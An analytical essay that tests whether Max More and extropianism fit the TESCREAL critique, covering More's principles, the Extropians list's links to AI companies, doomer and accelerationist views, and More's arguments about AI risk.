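Version 2.6 of More's principles calls coercion unacceptable even for the "good of the whole", which on the usual libertarian reading rules out taxing some people to treat others. Version 3.0 might allow subsidies for treatment, because it favours whatever laws best maintain a society's openness and progress. But the 2003 text still rejects coercing adults for the common good.

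In 1991 More had wanted less public support. He expected longer lives to raise the question of overpopulation, and he opposed governments making people choose between having children and having longevity treatment. He would instead make parents bear the social costs of their children, first by ending the education subsidies and welfare benefits that encourage large families. Goertzel's complaint is justified here, because poor parents would lose most from this and the essay offers them no help with the price of the treatment.

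### Billionaires and concentrated power

The earlier critics were writing about people with very little power. In 1995 the Extropy Institute had around 360 paying members, and More admitted to McClellan that it was scraping by. Five years later Goertzel thought it very unlikely that the extropians would ever have the power to force their ideas on anyone. Gebru and Torres think that the billionaires who fund AI companies now give related ideas that power. This makes the old charge far more serious, but applying it to extropianism also requires evidence that these billionaires got their politics from the movement, because rich founders have plenty of other reasons to like free markets.

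The charge of concentrated power fits More's texts badly in one respect. He distrusted experts who planned the future for everyone else, and a company trying to build a single superintelligence on behalf of humanity does something close to that. In 1991 he pictured advanced AI as many small agents bargaining with each other, as in a market.

Yet the Principles express much more suspicion of governments than of companies. The 2003 version opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", but in libertarian usage a firm that grows through voluntary contracts coerces nobody, however large it becomes. Both later versions also let people submit to the rules of "corporate entities" as long as they are free to leave. The freedom to leave protects employees and customers who have somewhere else to go, but it does little for people affected by a dominant AI company they never signed up with. More's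 preference for laws that keep a society open might justify breaking up such a company, but his 1991 rules would not, because they allow force only against those who violate other people's rights.

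## Whether extropianism explains the AI race and AI doom

The last charge against extropianism is that it is responsible for both the AI race and the fear of AI doom. The Extropy Institute closed four years before DeepMind began and nine years before OpenAI did. Extropianism could therefore have contributed only through its ideas and the people it brought together.

### The vision that doomers and accelerationists share

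In Truthdig, Torres cites Yudkowsky as an example of a doomer and Andreessen as an example of an accelerationist. Yudkowsky expects an AGI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks doom is very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. Torres places the Future of Life Institute between them; it called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. In Torres's view, they all share one vision and differ mainly over how likely doom is.

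In a later defence of the acronym, Torres compared Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, an accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. According to Torres, both men want superintelligence and want posthumans to colonise the universe. Verdon would build superintelligence as soon as possible and would not mind if it replaced humanity. Yudkowsky would wait until people know how to give it human values, so that people like him could survive to enjoy the result. If Torres is right, Yudkowsky is still a transhumanist, and his campaign to shut down AI research would end once someone solved that technical problem.

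The comparison weakens the claim that the two sides differ only on the odds of doom. Yudkowsky and Verdon also disagree about what would count as success, since Verdon would accept a future without humans. Torres calls such disputes "the narcissism of small differences". But this difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants humans to survive, even if it may look small to someone who rejects posthumanity altogether.

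Torres has better evidence for the narrower point about Yudkowsky. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to form a viable reproductive population. Then, he said, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." Someone who cared only about people now alive would be unlikely to answer that way.

But a person can fear that AI might kill everyone without being a transhumanist. Brennan points out that effective altruists often accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky therefore want similar policies for now, despite very different hopes for the future.

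Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would both look like believers in liberal democracy to a medieval peasant. Brennan objects that Torres treats the premises of a debate as the beliefs of everyone who joins it.

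Torres replies that they never claimed all TESCREALists were the same. Torres imagines a map of ideologies on a wall. Up close, the seven are in distinct places, but from across the room they seem to be in the same spot, with Torres and Gebru's own views several feet away. This is a reasonable way to describe a culture, but it is less useful for assigning responsibility, because that depends on what people did, and the doomers have tried to stop what the accelerationists want to speed up.

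Transhumanists also disagree about whether posthumans should replace humans. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) writes that most living transhumanists do not consider humanity's extinction necessary, unavoidable or desirable. He argues that new forms of life need not eliminate older ones, just as simple single-celled organisms found more niches after complex cells evolved. He complains that a significant segment of transhumanists overlook this point. Verdon's indifference may be a minority view, but establishing that would take a survey, which Ćirković does not offer.

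### From the Extropians list to the AI companies

Torres's strongest claim about extropianism is that the other ideologies all emerged from it or depended on it. Three members of the Extropians list have the clearest connections to AI.

Yudkowsky argued on the list that self-improving AI could lead to a very rapid leap in intelligence, which he wanted at the time. He later started the Singularity Institute and founded the Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel. Torres says the summit enabled DeepMind to get its first funding from Thiel.

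Goertzel worked for a time at Yudkowsky's institute and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". He got it from Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind. So this idea passed from a future founder of an AI company to a former extropian, though ideas may also have passed the other way.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and helped make AI risk an academic subject. In 2022 Musk shared one of Bostrom's papers with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written". The comment is good evidence that Musk admires Bostrom's ideas, but it doesn't show why he co-founded OpenAI seven years earlier.

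Thiel's investment is the best evidence of influence, because it links a particular event to a particular sum of money. But the event was a singularitarian one, and its connection to extropianism is indirect, through Yudkowsky, who had earlier tried out his ideas among extropians. To show that extropian ideas caused the investment, a historian would need more direct evidence, such as a letter in which a founder or investor credited those ideas.

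The range of people on the list makes it harder to infer what membership caused. Philosophy for Life says the list had only about 100 people in its early days, including robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, several inventors of cryptocurrency, and WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. Even if the list led Yudkowsky to work on AI, it did not lead Assange to do so. People who already cared about radical technology probably joined for company, and the list then gave them arguments, friends, and an audience. That would be a real influence, but a smaller one than giving them their goals.

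### Profit and the older ambition to build thinking machines

Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year, and a company whose AI could do most human work might capture a large share of it. That prospect gives investors enough reason to fund AI even if they do not believe in posthumans.

Profit explains the early years less well. When DeepMind started in 2010, AGI seemed remote and there was nothing to sell, so founders and investors probably needed some other reason to think AGI was worth attempting. The critics' explanation is most plausible for this period and weaker for the much more expensive race that followed. AI companies' shareholders would still want the product even if every TESCREAList left.

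The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and has challenged Lazar to explain how the AI race began without referring to all seven ideologies. Lazar's argument is stronger. AI researchers had hoped to build machines with human-level intelligence since the 1950s, decades before *Extropy* appeared. Even if a full history has to mention an ideology, the race might have happened without it. A history of DeepMind would also have to mention chess and video games, where its co-founder Demis Hassabis began, but nobody holds them responsible for the race.

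The critics can reasonably claim that former extropians helped popularise AGI as a goal and make its dangers a subject of research. They have not shown that AI companies would have behaved differently if More had never started Extropy magazine.

### More's replies to other critics

More has no known published reply that names TESCREAL, Gebru or Torres. None of the titles of the essays he published on his Substack, Extropic Thoughts, between March 2024 and September 2025 mentions them. He does answer other critics by name there. In September 2025, for example, he wrote that the journalist Matt Taibbi and Aaron Kheriaty had misrepresented transhumanism. He may have commented on TESCREAL elsewhere, such as on social media.

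The closest More came to a reply was "True Transhumanism", a series he began in October 2023, four months after Torres explained the acronym in Truthdig. But he had other opponents in mind. He was about to debate Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* describes transhumanism as a war against humanity, and he quoted Patrick Wood, who calls it "a clear and present danger" to everyone on earth. More wrote that criticism was coming increasingly from conservative and religious writers.

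The series also expands on much older work. More replied to the philosopher Don Ihde in 2008, and his statement that transhumanism is about "continual improvement, not perfection or paradise" already appears in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*. That statement predates the TESCREAL argument by fifteen years, so it was not written as a reply to it.

Three of the denials in the 2023 essay nevertheless bear on the charge.

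More rejects the idea of paradise as a perfect final state, which is consistent with his principle of perpetual progress. But transhumanism, as he prefers to define it, still aims to take intelligent life "beyond its current human form". He therefore wants much the same kind of change as the people Torres calls utopians.

More also denies that transhumanism is about "creating a machine god to rule us". Torres had written that AGI is supposed to be such a god, able to solve all our problems. The denial fits the market of small AI agents he pictured in 1991. It does not mean he opposes AGI, and he has since argued for using it.

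Finally, More says that transhumanism is not singularitarianism. He is right that the definitions differ, since people can want longer lives without expecting a sudden leap to superintelligence. But this does not refute Torres, who also treats the two as distinct ideologies and claims only that they overlap and that one grew out of the other. More's essays on AI are more useful here because they show whether he expects the leap himself.

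### What More thinks about AI

In 2023, More published an essay on AI called "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". Another futurist, David Wood (2023), wrote in *The rise of AI* that the essay offered only two choices, either to stop AI out of fear or to hurry to obtain its benefits. He wanted a third, which he called responsible development. (He is not the Patrick Wood whom More quoted.)

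Wood also disputed how More estimated the danger. More had borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, all of which would have to hold for AI to destroy humanity. The AI would have to be intelligent, agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If each condition had an even chance and they were all independent, multiplying the eight probabilities would give a risk of one in 256, or about 0.4%. Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so the risks should add up. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of about 19%.

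More replied in the comments that he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities and had ended up presenting his own list of obstacles to disaster instead. He still thought that approach mostly suitable for the scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he agreed that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks. This is a substantial concession, though it leaves his low estimate of doom unchanged. Wood's objection also applies to doom if it could happen in more than one way.

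He rejected the charge of binary thinking. He pointed out that he wanted AI companies to face liability, product recalls and insurance requirements, and that these measures would slow development compared with doing nothing. An accelerationist would have asked for an exemption from such rules. He opposed a central department of AI because he expected any such agency to serve its own incentives or fall under the influence of the industry it regulated. His distrust of the state is the most recognisably extropian part of his position, but also the part least suited to the risk of extinction. Wood had distinguished global ruin from local harm, from which people can learn, and liability cannot work after global ruin because nobody would be left to bring a claim.

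More has doubted the singularity for much longer. In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he called the idea "a little bit too 'singular'" because it assumes that many technologies will take off at the same pace. He expected a "Surge" that might trail off. In 2025, he argued in "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" that companies, economies and people adapt too slowly for an abrupt transformation, and that human-level AI would not automatically lead to superintelligence. In the comments on his next essay, "The Non-Singular Singularity", a reader noted that American productivity grew by 110% from 1950 to 1985 but by only 79% in the following 35 years. Someone who appears to be More agreed that recent decades gave little support to a smooth exponential, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend.

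In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco reports that More has become more cautious about the near future. He doubts that today's large language models will lead to superintelligence, or solve a problem as hard as ageing any time soon. He may be wrong, but his doubts make him an unlikely source of the belief that superintelligence is about to arrive.

On 9 January 2026, More debated AI online with Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list. Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. More stressed the risk of not having AGI, arguing that ageing is killing everyone now alive and that AGI could help prevent this. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) quotes Vita-More as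 saying that the four had known each other for decades and were "not aligned".

Torres could cite this debate as an example of one community arguing over how to reach its shared future. More's case for AGI is transhumanist. But he and Yudkowsky spent years on the same list and came to opposite conclusions, and Yudkowsky had earlier been an enthusiast himself. Their extropian past helps to explain why both care so much about superintelligence, but not which side each took.

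### More and the seven letters

The table shows how More relates to each ideology, based on his record. The middle column shows whether he endorses it, as Torres's stricter definition of a TESCREAList requires. The last column shows whether he is linked to it, which is enough under the looser definition.

| Ideology | Does More endorse it? | Is he linked to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Yes. He wrote its modern definition | Yes |
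| Extropianism | Yes. He wrote its principles | Yes |
| Singularitarianism | No. He expects a surge and denies that transhumanism implies a singularity | Yes, through the list and his exchanges with Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Partly. "Boundless expansion" was an early extropian principle, but that does not commit him to Goertzel's manifesto | Yes, through Goertzel |
| Rationalism | Not the LessWrong kind. He values "critical rationalism" but rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI | Yes, through Yudkowsky |
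| Effective altruism | No known endorsement | Only through other people |
| Longtermism | No known endorsement. His argument for AGI appeals to people now alive | Yes, through Bostrom |

Max More clearly endorses two of the seven TESCREAL ideologies and partly endorses a third, cosmism, but the strict definition requires four. A critic could reach four by counting cosmism in full and treating any commitment to reason as rationalism, but that would also make rationalists of many people who have never heard of LessWrong.

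Under the loose definition, he has links to at least six. Most of those links are through people he knew from one email list. The same method would connect Yudkowsky to More's politics or Assange to cosmism.

Torres has since added that a TESCREAList must believe people ought to create a new posthuman species, a requirement that may be fairer than either definition. Max More probably meets it, since he wants intelligent life to evolve beyond its present human form, although he also says that transhumanism is not posthumanism. But Torres offers this as a necessary condition, so meeting it is not enough to make someone a TESCREAList. A person can also hope humanity will become posthuman without wanting a race to build AGI or expecting one to end in extinction.
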